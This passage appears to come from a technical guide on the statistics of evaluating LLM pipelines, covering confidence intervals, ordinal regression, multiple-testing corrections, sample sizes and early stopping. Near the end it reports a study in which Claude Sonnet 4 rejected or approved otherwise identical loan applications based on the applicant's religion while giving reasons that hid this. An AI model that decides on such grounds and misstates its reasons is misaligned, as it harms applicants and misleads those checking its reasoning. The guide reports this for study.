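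Miller instead recommends using the central limit theorem to calculate standard errors, with a confidence interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean score. Miller's stated conditions are that the scores have finite variance and the number of questions is large. Bowyer and colleagues accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of questions, so they and Miller disagree about sets with tens or a few hundred. Miller applies the formula to HumanEval, whose 164 problems put it within the range Bowyer and colleagues warn about.

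Although their recommendations differ, both papers recommend error bars on every result, paired comparisons when both models answer the same questions, and an adjustment for questions that come in groups. Neither recommends the bootstrap for a simple average. Miller considers it unnecessary, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow. It is still popular. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for model judges, describes it as "well-suited to simple proportions", although Bowyer and colleagues saw it fail in that case.

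Rubric scores are not right-or-wrong, so Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, is closer to the running example. Arawjo simulated sets of 15 to 100 items with several types of score, including 1-to-5 ratings that bunch near the top. For a single average, bootstrap intervals labelled 95% had the following coverage:

| Items | Right-or-wrong scores | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
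|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 92.1% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 93.5% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 94.6% |

Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. For ratings, their coverage was only slightly below the nominal level on average, but it fell to 83.4% in the worst case.

For paired right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test and the Bonett-Price interval. The interval adds one imaginary case to each kind of disagreement, then applies the ordinary formula. It had better worst-case coverage than the paired method of Bowyer and colleagues and ran much faster. For the share of fives in the running example, it gives −10 to +24 percentage points, nearly the same as the t interval.

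For paired ratings, Arawjo suggests a Bayesian interval and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, although no test clearly beat the others and the paired t test also performed well. A team with about 40 ordinary rubric differences can therefore use the t interval without much worry. A different method is better when the scores are pass or fail, or when almost none of them change between versions.

### Ordinal regression

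Averaging scores treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. Switching to a rank test doesn't always avoid this assumption. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test subtracts the scores before ranking the differences, so it also relies on the size of the steps. The sign test avoids the assumption because it uses only the direction of each difference.

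Ordinal regression drops the assumption and still uses all the levels. It fits the model of latent quality and cut-points from the worked example to real scores:

P(score ≤ k) = Φ(cₖ − βx − uᵢ)

Here cₖ is the upper cut-point of level k, uᵢ is how easy item i is, and x is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one. The regression estimates the cut-points and β, the new version's gain in latent quality, which the team wants to know. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related model with an extra term for each judge's severity.

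Howcroft and Rieser compared this approach with linear regression in simulations of human ratings. They first fitted ordinal models to six sets of ratings of machine-written text to get realistic cut-points and amounts of variation. They then simulated studies with 50, 100 or 500 items, 3 or 10 ratings per item, and gains from a quarter of the distance between cut-points to the full distance. For each combination, they ran 100 simulated studies and counted how often each model detected the gain.

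The ordinal model detected the gain more often than the linear model in every setting, especially when the gain was small and the ratings varied a lot. With 50 items, the ordinal model had about as much power as the linear model had with 100.

That is a large advantage, but a team may not get all of it. Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from an ordinal model, so the ordinal analysis matched the data by design. With 100 runs per combination, each estimate of power has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Their studies also had several human ratings per item, while the running example has one score per answer. Arawjo notes that models with item effects are hard to fit to small evaluations.

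Few researchers use ordinal regression. Syiem and Velloso counted 594 analyses of ordinal data in a random sample of 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, and only ten of those analyses used it.

An ordinal model, like a Tobit model, can estimate differences above the top score only by assuming how they are distributed. In the running example, the evidence for a gain is still that seven items rose to a 5 and four fell below it. A logistic ordinal model that compares scores within items gives estimated odds of a 5 that are 7/4 = 1.75 times as high for the new version, with an exact 95% interval from 0.44 to 8.2.

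If the new version had scored 5 on all 40 items, β would have no finite estimate, because a larger β would always fit the data slightly better. A Bayesian model would give a finite estimate, but the upper limit of its interval would depend mostly on the prior.

### Comparing the share at each score level

A team can also avoid assumptions about the steps by comparing the share of answers at or below each level. Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes*, propose this for evaluations of language models. If F(k) is the share of answers scoring k or less, then

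Δ(k) = F(k) for the new version − F(k) for the old version

A negative value means that the new version has fewer low scores. In their example, both versions have a median rating of 3, but the share of answers with the lowest rating falls from 20% to 10%. Δ(1) shows this 10-percentage-point drop, which for many products is the change that matters most. Renumbering the levels doesn't change the result as long as their order stays the same.

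Checking four boundaries instead of one makes it more likely that at least one will show a large change by chance. Hirata and colleagues therefore calculate a single band that covers all the boundaries. They repeatedly give each item's contribution a random plus or minus sign, record the largest standardised change at any boundary each time, and use the 95th percentile of those maxima in place of 1.96. This multiplier would be about 2.49 for four unrelated boundaries, but it is usually smaller because real boundaries are related.

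In the running example, the whole difference comes from the boundary between 4 and 5, so comparing score levels adds no evidence that the difference is real. No answer crossed the boundary between 3 and 4, so the estimated standard error there is zero and the bands must exclude that boundary. The bands are also approximate with 40 items because they rely on large-sample theory.

### When the claim is about human judgement

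All these tests use the judge's scores as the outcome. If a model judge gives the new version slightly higher scores because of something such as its length, a test can correctly detect a difference in scores that human graders wouldn't reproduce.

Close agreement between the judge and human graders doesn't remove this risk. In Arawjo's simulations with 1-to-5 ratings, many measures of agreement were around 0.80 to 0.90 when false positives were most common. Researchers often call such values "almost perfect". False positives may peak there because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias stands out.

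Prediction-powered inference corrects for such bias with a small sample of human grades. In its simplest form, the calculation is

corrected delta = judge's delta on all items + (human delta − judge's delta) on the human-graded items

If the judge overestimates the gain by 0.1 on the items that people also graded, the correction subtracts 0.1 from the overall delta. The team must choose those items at random. The correction has its own sampling error, so it needs more than a handful of human grades. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human-graded items and 50 items in total, which rules out the running example, with its 40 items. It may be simpler to have people grade all 40.

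### Many criteria and one favourite

Rubrics usually have several criteria, and a team with a flat total will want to know whether any of them improved. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 is 23% with five criteria, 40% with ten and 64% with 20. Scores on different criteria usually rise and fall together, which lowers these figures, but a false positive is still more likely than with a single test.

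Corrections for multiple testing set a stricter standard. Suppose that five criteria have p-values of .008, .012, .03, .20 and .60:

- Bonferroni's correction divides .05 by the number of tests. Only the criterion with p = .008 is below the resulting limit of .01.
- Holm's correction starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the limit after each success, from .05/5 to .05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The criteria with p = .008 and p = .012 pass, and .03 fails against .0167.
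- The Benjamini-Hochberg method accepts the three smallest p-values here. It limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, and not the chance of any false finding at all.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's and never flags fewer effects, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's. The difference can be small, though. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) planted known effects in test data, and the two methods flagged almost the same cases. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of what it flagged was real. It is better suited to choosing criteria for further study than to claiming that a particular criterion improved.

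Arawjo had good results with the Romano-Wolf method but recommends it only for 30 items or more. The method resamples related comparisons together, so it doesn't over-correct when they overlap.

The correction has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it doesn't report. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published accuracies of nine language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although each would have had a p-value below .05 without the correction. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies and couldn't compare the models question by question. A paired analysis might have separated more of them.

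The lesson-planning study has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its one significant criterion, active learning (p = .014), narrowly misses the .0125 threshold that both Bonferroni's and Holm's methods set for the smallest of four p-values.

Picking the best criterion after seeing the results also exaggerates its gain. If five independent criteria have no true gain and each delta has a standard error of 0.083, the largest of the five deltas will average about 0.10. That is larger than the delta in the running example, and a team could easily come up with an explanation for it.

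A team is safer naming one or two main criteria before grading and treating the rest as exploratory. If the change was meant to improve sourcing, for example, the team can test sourcing at the .05 level without correcting for the other criteria, as long as it reports the result either way. If another criterion looks promising only after grading, the team needs to test that criterion alone on a new set of items.

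## Working out how many items are needed

With 40 items, the 95% interval for the running example's delta extends from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.24. A team can predict the width of that interval before grading the full set, to check whether the planned evaluation could detect the gain it is looking for.

### From the standard error to a number of items

Suppose the true gain is δ and the paired differences have a standard deviation of σ. Over n items, the standard error of the delta is σ/√n. The test reports a gain when the delta is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the team repeated the evaluation many times, the deltas would spread around δ, and 80% of them would be above δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the threshold:

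δ − 0.84 × σ/√n = 1.96 × σ/√n

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 7.85 × σ² / δ²

If the number of items is fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable difference:

δ = 2.80 × σ/√n

Because δ is squared in the first formula, halving it quadruples the number of items. Raising the power from 80% to 90% changes 7.85 to 10.5, which increases the number of items by about a third.

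Miller applies the formula to scores between 0 and 1 whose paired differences have a variance of 1/9. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 items, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. With the corrected variance of 1/12, the requirement is 727 items. The example leaves out the randomness in each version's answers to the same item. If each version answers every item once, and this randomness adds a variance of 1/6 per version, the requirement rises to about 3,600 items. Collecting several answers per item would lower it.

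In the running example, the paired differences have a variance of 0.276, so with 40 items the team can detect a gain of about 0.23 points, which is more than half of the old version's 0.40 points of headroom. If the true gain is 0.075, the team has only about a 15% chance of detecting it with 40 items and would need about 386 items for 80% power.

Dividing δ by σ gives a standardized difference, which makes it possible to use one table for any rubric.

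| Standardized paired difference (δ/σ) | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 785 |

The running example's delta is 0.14 on this scale. The table uses the normal approximation, and a t test needs about two more items than each row shows.

For preferences, the test asks whether the win rate p differs from one half. The standard deviation of a single comparison is 0.5 if judges have no preference and √[p(1 − p)] if the true win rate is p, so

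n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √[p(1 − p)])² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

Both tables assume 80% power, a two-sided 5% level and independent items. The second counts only comparisons with a winner, so if judges call a tie on a fifth of the pairs, a team needs 106 pairs to get 85 decisive ones. The running example has 40 comparisons, which is enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 72%. If the true rate is 65%, the result would be significant slightly less than half the time. Neither table covers rare but serious failures, which require much larger samples.

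### What happens when samples are too small

Language technology researchers largely ignored these calculations until Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) checked how much power typical experiments had, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. In their opening example, 65% of people prefer a dialogue system. An experiment with 100 people would detect a significant preference more than 80% of the time, compared with only about 30% for an experiment with 25.

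With a small sample, significant results also exaggerate the difference between the systems. With 25 people, an exact test needs at least 18 votes for the better system, so any significant preference for it will be 72% or more. In the running example, a delta on 40 items must be at least about 0.17 to be significant, so if the true gain is 0.075, any significant gain the team reports will be more than twice the real one.

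Card and colleagues compared the improvements that papers had claimed on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with the smallest differences those tests could detect. On three of the tests, the average claimed improvement was too small:

| Test | Examples | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
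| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |

They suggested that researchers consider retiring the last two as a basis for comparing models.

They also collected 117 comparisons based on human ratings from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, people had rated 100 items or fewer, usually with three ratings per item. Simulations with realistic variation between raters suggested that three raters and 100 items can reliably detect only large differences, of at least 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when raters varied little, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on that scale took ten or more ratings for each of the 100 items. The comparisons are old, but a team today can run into the same limits if it asks three colleagues to rate 100 answers.

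Their method of estimating power by simulation is useful for crowded rubric scores, where the normal approximation may be poor. For each item, the team sets the chances that the score rises, falls or stays the same. It then generates thousands of data sets of a given size, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

### When comparisons need fewer items than scores

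The latent-quality example makes it possible to compare the two methods on the same improvement. If the new version is better by half a standard deviation of quality, it wins 64% of comparisons wherever it starts on the scale, so a team needs about 100 comparisons. The number of items for the rubric depends on the old version's mean score. Treating the two versions' scores as independent gives these figures:

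| Old version's mean | Old answers scoring 5 | Items for the rubric | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 7% | 69 | 100 |
| 4.32 | 50% | 89 | 100 |
| 4.48 | 60% | 101 | 100 |
| 4.82 | 84% | 184 | 100 |

In the middle of the scale, the rubric needs fewer items than the comparisons. An infinitely fine scale would need 63 items, so using only five levels loses little information there, whereas a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. Near the top, most improvements no longer change the score, and the rubric needs almost twice as many items as the comparisons. The two methods need the same number of items at a mean score of about 4.5. The running example, with a mean of 4.60 and 65% of answers scoring 5, is only slightly past that point. A team therefore shouldn't assume that comparisons always need fewer items.

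These figures assume that quality is normally distributed with the same spread for both versions, that the cut-points are one standard deviation apart, and that the quality of one version's answer to an item is unrelated to the quality of the other's. A correlation of 0.5 between those qualities would reduce the number of comparisons needed to about 51 and nearly halve the number of items the rubric needs in the middle of the scale. It would help the rubric less near the top, because two sets of scores that are mostly fives correlate weakly even when the underlying qualities correlate more strongly.

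The table also assumes that judges perceive quality without error in both formats. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether the format changes the error. In seven experiments with 100 people each, they randomly assigned participants either to give numbers or to say which of two things had the larger number. The tasks included judging distances between cities and people's ages from photographs. They converted the numerical answers into comparisons so that the two groups' errors could be compared directly.

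| Task | Error when comparing | Error when giving numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Originality and clarity of product taglines | 29% | 31% |

In all seven tasks, people who compared items made fewer errors than people who scored them. The advantage was smallest for the taglines, the task closest to judging an AI system's answers. Shah and colleagues conclude that scores can be less informative than direct comparisons, even though anyone can derive a comparison from two scores, because people don't compare things by first scoring each one. They recommend measuring the error of both formats on a few cases with known answers before choosing.

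Expert time matters as well as the number of items. At the median speeds of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, scoring both versions on 69 items takes almost 11 hours, while 100 comparisons take a little over three. Comparisons can therefore take less expert time even when they need more items. With a model judge, running each pair in both orders uses up some of the time saved.

The choice between scores and comparisons shouldn't rest on efficiency alone. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) advises planners of clinical trials not to pick an outcome simply because it needs the smallest sample. A team that must show that its system's answers meet a fixed standard needs scores, even if a few comparisons would be enough to reveal a preference.

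### Preferences that vary from prompt to prompt

A single win rate can combine prompts on which the new version is much better with others on which it is worse. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examines how this variation affects detection, using a margin δᵢ for each type of prompt, defined as the distance of its win rate from one half. For the best possible test, each judgment provides roughly 2δᵢ² of information, so doubling the margin quadruples the information.

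The paper proves that when many prompt types carry similar amounts of information, no allocation that favors the most revealing ones does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to how often it occurs. A two-stage design, which screens all types and then concentrates on the promising ones, helps only when a few types carry most of the information. Even then, a win rate from the selected prompts no longer describes what users in general would prefer.

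Squaring the margins also removes their sign. If the new version wins 60% of comparisons on coding prompts and 40% on an equal number of writing prompts, both kinds are informative, but the overall win rate is 50%. More comparisons would only make that estimate more precise. So a team that expects a change to help one kind of prompt should name that kind beforehand and include enough of those prompts to test them separately.

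With one comparison per item, this variation does not change the table of win rates, because the variance of a win or loss is p(1 − p) for any mix of prompts with an overall win rate of p. It does matter when several people judge the same pair. Suppose the true win rate is 80% on half of the items and 40% on the rest, for an average of 60%. With five judgments per item, a team needs about 63 items, or 315 judgments, compared with only 194 judgments if each one uses a new item.

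The paper also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people write their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, six had win rates within ten points of 50%. Their median distance from 50% was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 votes to detect with 90% power, or 378 with 80%. Two versions of one pipeline probably differ less than two separate models, so their win rates will often be in this range.

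The variation between prompts was about a third lower on MT-Bench's curated prompts than on Arena's, and the paper attributes its larger margins on MT-Bench to this. That explanation is shaky because hardly any Arena prompt appears twice. A prompt's "win rate" is therefore usually a single vote, 0 or 1, and the luck of that vote counts as a difference between prompts. Adding the variation within prompts to both figures reduces the ratio of Arena's variation to MT-Bench's from about 1.5 to 1.3. Carefully chosen prompts may well make differences between systems easier to detect, but these data are weak evidence of how much.

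### Checking a comparison that already exists

The formula for n can also show whether a published comparison had enough items for the difference it reports. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates the number N* needed to detect a gap as large as the observed one with 80% power. Dividing the actual number of items N by N* gives the resolution ratio:

q = N / N*

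Kotawala calls a gap resolved if q is at least 1. For the running example, q is 40/386, or about 0.10.

Kotawala applied this to five open models on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Of the 40 pairwise comparisons, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of up to 2 percentage points. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved.

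An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. A gap is significant at 1.96 standard errors from zero but resolved only at 2.80, so a result with a p-value just below .05 has a ratio of about one half. One of the four unresolved MMLU-Pro gaps had a p-value of .008. For a single comparison, as Kotawala acknowledges, q is the test statistic on another scale and adds no evidence. It shows how far a set of items falls short of the number needed, but a low ratio does not prove that two models are equal.

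When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters, the number of unresolved gaps rose from four to six. The clearest case was a 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models. Detecting it would take 433 questions if they were treated as independent, but 13,621 with clustering, because the gap came mainly from particular subjects. This correction makes sense for a claim about subjects in general, but it isn't needed for a claim about only these 14, because a new set of questions would cover the same subjects. Other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine gaps unresolved.

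Kotawala checked the formula on real data by drawing repeated samples of N* questions for three pairs of models and running the planned test on each sample. The test detected the gap in 80–83% of samples, close to the target of 80%.

Kotawala also describes a shortcut that gives only about half the required sample. Suppose two versions have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their scores have a correlation of 0.30. The paired formula gives 1,028 items. Someone using a calculator for unpaired data might get 736 items per group, multiply by 1 − 0.30 to account for pairing, and arrive at 515. This is too few because the shortcut includes the variance of only one version's scores, while the variance of the difference depends on both.

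The arithmetic is right, but Kotawala may be wrong to attribute the figure of 736 to three common tools. One of them, a function for two proportions in the statistical language R, uses the standard two-group formula. That formula gives about 1,471 items per group, and multiplying this by 0.70 comes close to the right answer. A one-group test against a known accuracy of 60% would need 736 items. Kotawala also describes Miller's formula as unpaired, although its variance term subtracts the covariance between the two models. A team can avoid these confusions by subtracting the scores item by item and using the variance of those differences in the calculation.

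### Choosing δ before the run

The 386 items for the running example are enough only if the true gain is at least the observed 0.075. The interval around the observed gain includes 0.24, which would take about 38 items to detect, and zero, which would leave no gain to detect. The observed gain is therefore a poor basis for planning the next evaluation.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends setting δ to the smallest change that would alter the engineering decision, rather than the difference the team hopes to report. For instance, if the new version costs twice as much to run, the team should ask how much better its answers would have to be for anyone to pay for it. Cook and colleagues say the target difference should be realistic and important to someone affected by the result. They allow a target above the smallest important difference if a larger one is plausible or if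 only a larger one would change practice.

A rubric point has no obvious practical meaning, so the team needs something to compare it with. One method that Cook and colleagues favour ties the outcome to a recognisable change. A team could regrade answers from before and after an earlier update that users clearly noticed, and use the difference in scores as a reference, provided the earlier scores were about as close to the maximum as the current ones. Another method is to ask the people who will use the system how large a change would matter to them. Cook and colleagues treat conventional labels, such as "medium" for half a standard deviation, as a last resort.

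Suppose the team in the running example decides that a gain below 0.15 would not justify the new version's cost. A gain of 0.15 is a net rise of one level on 15 answers in every 100. With the observed variance of 0.276, the team needs 97 items for a target gain of 0.15, 217 for 0.10 and 55 for 0.20. Cook and colleagues recommend calculating such alternatives because small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the required sample size.

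### Using a pilot for its variance, not its delta

A pilot can be used to estimate the variance, but it is usually too small to estimate δ reliably. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recommends estimating the preference margin from 30 to 100 judgments and entering it in the formula. In its example, the new model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, so the formula requires 731 judgments for 90% power. But the Wilson interval for that pilot runs from 42%, where the new model is worse than the old one, to 69%, where fewer than 80 judgments would be enough.

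Cook and colleagues advise against using the gain seen in a pilot to set the size of the main evaluation, but recommend pilots for estimating quantities such as the standard deviation. Teams also tend to continue only when the pilot looks encouraging, and such pilots overestimate the gain on average, so the main evaluation will be too small.

The variance estimate is also uncertain. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015) warn in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* that pilot trials often estimate the standard deviation imprecisely. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study, found that small pilots tend to underestimate the standard deviation. With more than 50 participants, the error was negligible on average, but estimates from individual pilots still varied considerably.

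In the running example, every change was a single point, so the variance is almost the same as the share of items that changed, 11 of 40. A 95% interval for that share runs from 16% to 43%, so for a target of 0.15, the team could need anywhere from about 56 to 149 items. If items are easy to add, the team should plan for the upper part of that range.

### Why stopping when the result looks good invalidates the test

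A team that tests after each batch of graded items and stops once p falls below .05 is more likely to get a false positive, because each extra test can produce a significant result by chance. If the versions are equally good and the team tests at five evenly spaced points, the probability of at least one false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. The calculation for n also no longer applies, because it assumes a single test at the end.

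Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a more extreme case. They ranked six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and checked the results 200 times, using two standard tests with a correction for the number of model pairs. Depending on the test, 30% or 51% of runs contained at least one false claim that one model was better than another. With a single planned check, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%, so the repeated checking caused most of the errors.

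Extending an evaluation because its result was not significant has the same effect. If the team in the running example adds 346 items to the original 40 and tests all 386 at the .05 level, it gets two chances at a false positive, and the combined rate is about 9%. The simplest solution is to treat the first 40 as a pilot and run the test only on new items.

Teams that want the option to stop early can use group-sequential testing, a method from clinical trials that *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies to model evaluation. The team schedules its checks in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each than it would for a single test. With one check halfway and one at the end, a common version requires p below about .029 at both checks. The maximum sample rises by about 11%, so a plan for 97 items becomes one for 108, with a chance to stop after 54.

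Anytime-valid tests allow a check after every item. Khosravi and Huo build theirs from imaginary bets. A gambler starts with one unit and stakes a fixed share of their wealth on the new version at each comparison. If neither version is better, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The team can therefore stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20 units. In the running example, with 26 wins and 14 losses, a gambler who stakes 20% each time finishes with 1.2²⁶ × 0.8¹⁴, or about 5 units, which is well short of 20.

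In Kotawala's simulations, an anytime-valid test, which can be stopped at any point, needed on average 1.8 to 2.3 times as many items as a fixed-sample test. If a team can set the number of items in advance and wait for all the results, a fixed-sample test is therefore more efficient. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) presents a method intended to reduce the cost of human labels in such tests. A model judge assesses every answer, and its assessments help choose which prompts people should label.

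Some Bayesians don't think looking early is a problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the data and the prior, not on why the team stopped collecting data. This is correct within the Bayesian framework. If real gains are distributed as the prior assumes, conclusions given a 95% probability will be right 95% of the time under any stopping rule. But this doesn't limit how often a team will announce a gain when there is none. A team that checks after every item and stops when the probability of a gain reaches 97.5% will make this mistake more often than a team that checks once, and a prior that makes large gains too plausible makes this worse.

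*Knowing When to Stop* also requires that the items graded so far represent the whole set and that the model behaves consistently throughout the run. Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, doesn't shuffle items by default. If the easy prompts come first in the file, a team that stops early will have tested the new version only on easy prompts, and neither a Bayesian analysis nor an anytime-valid test can correct for the prompts the team never ran.

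## What a claim of better reasoning or greater trustworthiness needs

Suppose the rubric in the running example has lines for "reasoning" and "trustworthiness", and the new version scores higher on both. Those scores record a judge's impression of the answers. An answer with numbered steps and a cited source can look well reasoned and trustworthy even if the steps don't follow from each other and the source doesn't exist. Adding items makes the estimate of the judge's impression more precise, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning is valid or the sources are real.

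Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied how judges combine several criteria using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a model judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. They asked the judge for an overall preference and separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.727 for safety. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because one general impression could have influenced all the scores. A general impression could influence a rubric's reasoning score in the same way.

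In another test, changing one important fact in each of one model's answers lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is uneven because the sarcasm affected whole answers and the error only one claim. Still, an answer could contain a major error and lose little of its score.

Those judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured bias towards padded answers at 0.547 for a very small judge and about 0.13 for the strongest ones.

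### Thirty problems at 80% accuracy

Tasks with answers that a program can check give more direct evidence of reasoning. Many of these tests are small, though. AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use for language models, has only 30 problems in a typical test set. If a pipeline solves 80% of them in one run, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points

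If the old version solved 24 of 30 problems (80%), the 95% Wilson interval runs from 63% to 90%. Testing both versions on the same problems helps less than a team might hope. With one run per version, the new version would have to solve all 30 to show a significant improvement on an exact sign test (p = .03).

Repeated runs reduce the part of this noise that comes from luck. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs and recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME, which has 30 problems. The figure of 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because luck alone cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points on 30 independent problems, and the largest in their main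 results for AIME 2024 is 8.9.

They then retested models whose developers had reported better reasoning after further training. The models below all started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and each score is an average over ten runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
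| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They did confirm DeepScaleR's gain, which was 8.3 points on AIME 2024 with a standard error of about 2.6. That standard error reflects only chance variation in results on those 30 problems, so the similar gain on the 2025 problems is important evidence that the improvement carries over to new ones.

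Several studies from 2026 found the same fragility in other kinds of changes:

- Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested a method that samples many answers and gives more weight to those the model considers probable. On 80 database questions it beat a plain majority vote by 2.5 points, or two questions. On 200 questions it was 0.25 points behind. They calculated that 80 questions could reliably detect only gaps of at least five points.
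- *Scientific Agents* (2026) measured the effect of a profession-specific system prompt three times on the same 280 questions. The differences were +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 points. A team that had made only the first run might have announced an improvement.
- Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on 500 software tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a gain of two or three points between single runs may be noise.

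Repeating an evaluation may still not show which version is better. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reran an old and a new version of the software around a game-playing agent three times each on 20 games. For one change that had seemed to make little difference, the new estimate was −1.15, with an interval from −9.64 to 7.33. Some gains remain after repetition. *TGRL* (2026) reports that its training method beat a standard one by 3.0 to 6.9 points on AIME, averaged over five repeated evaluations.

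A team can measure its own noise by running the old version twice and treating the second run as if it came from a new version. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with an unchanged model on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem at temperature zero. Six problems appeared newly solved and nine newly lost. One such comparison may not be enough, because the false-alarm rate for another of their measures was zero in a single comparison but 5.8% over 110.

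A claim about a training method also needs several training runs. Xu and colleagues trained a model three times on answers that agreed with its own majority vote, and accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. Repeatedly testing only the first model would have measured its gain more precisely but would not have shown that the method was unreliable.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A pipeline can reach the right answer through a faulty argument, so correct answers alone don't show that its stated reasoning is sound. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models write proofs in a simplified logical language. A program checks every step, ignores minor slips in notation and reports the first substantial error.

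The results can differ greatly from those of an answer-only test. GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% on MATH-500 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91%, but on one of the proof-writing tasks they scored 35% and 94%. So models with similar scores on final answers can still differ a lot in their ability to construct a valid argument. Because the two tests have different problems, this comparison doesn't show how many of GPT-4.1's correct MATH-500 answers had faulty steps. Models also often used steps in their proofs that they correctly rejected when shown them in isolation.

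Partial credit can hide invalid steps too. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), where experts graded university-level proofs, models often earned high partial scores in some subjects without producing a fully rigorous proof. A team that grades steps should report the share of answers with no invalid step as well as the average score. Otherwise, a version that gets nine out of ten steps right on every problem may look better than one that produces a complete proof for most problems but fails badly on the rest.

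Most pipelines don't produce formal proofs, but a subject expert can apply a similar test by marking the first step in each answer that doesn't follow, without knowing which version produced the answer. A model judge can do this too if tests first show that it can find errors planted in otherwise sound answers.

Even valid steps may not explain why the system reached its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looks for details that change a model's decision without appearing in its stated reasons. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, calling it an insurmountable problem in the rejection and a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. A judge who read only one of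 these answers could reasonably give it full marks for reasoning.

Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests details that might influence a decision, such as gender or writing style.
2. For each detail, it writes two versions of every application it uses in the test, one that emphasises the detail and one that plays it down or removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and the study applies McNemar's test to the decisions that flip, with a correction for the number of details.
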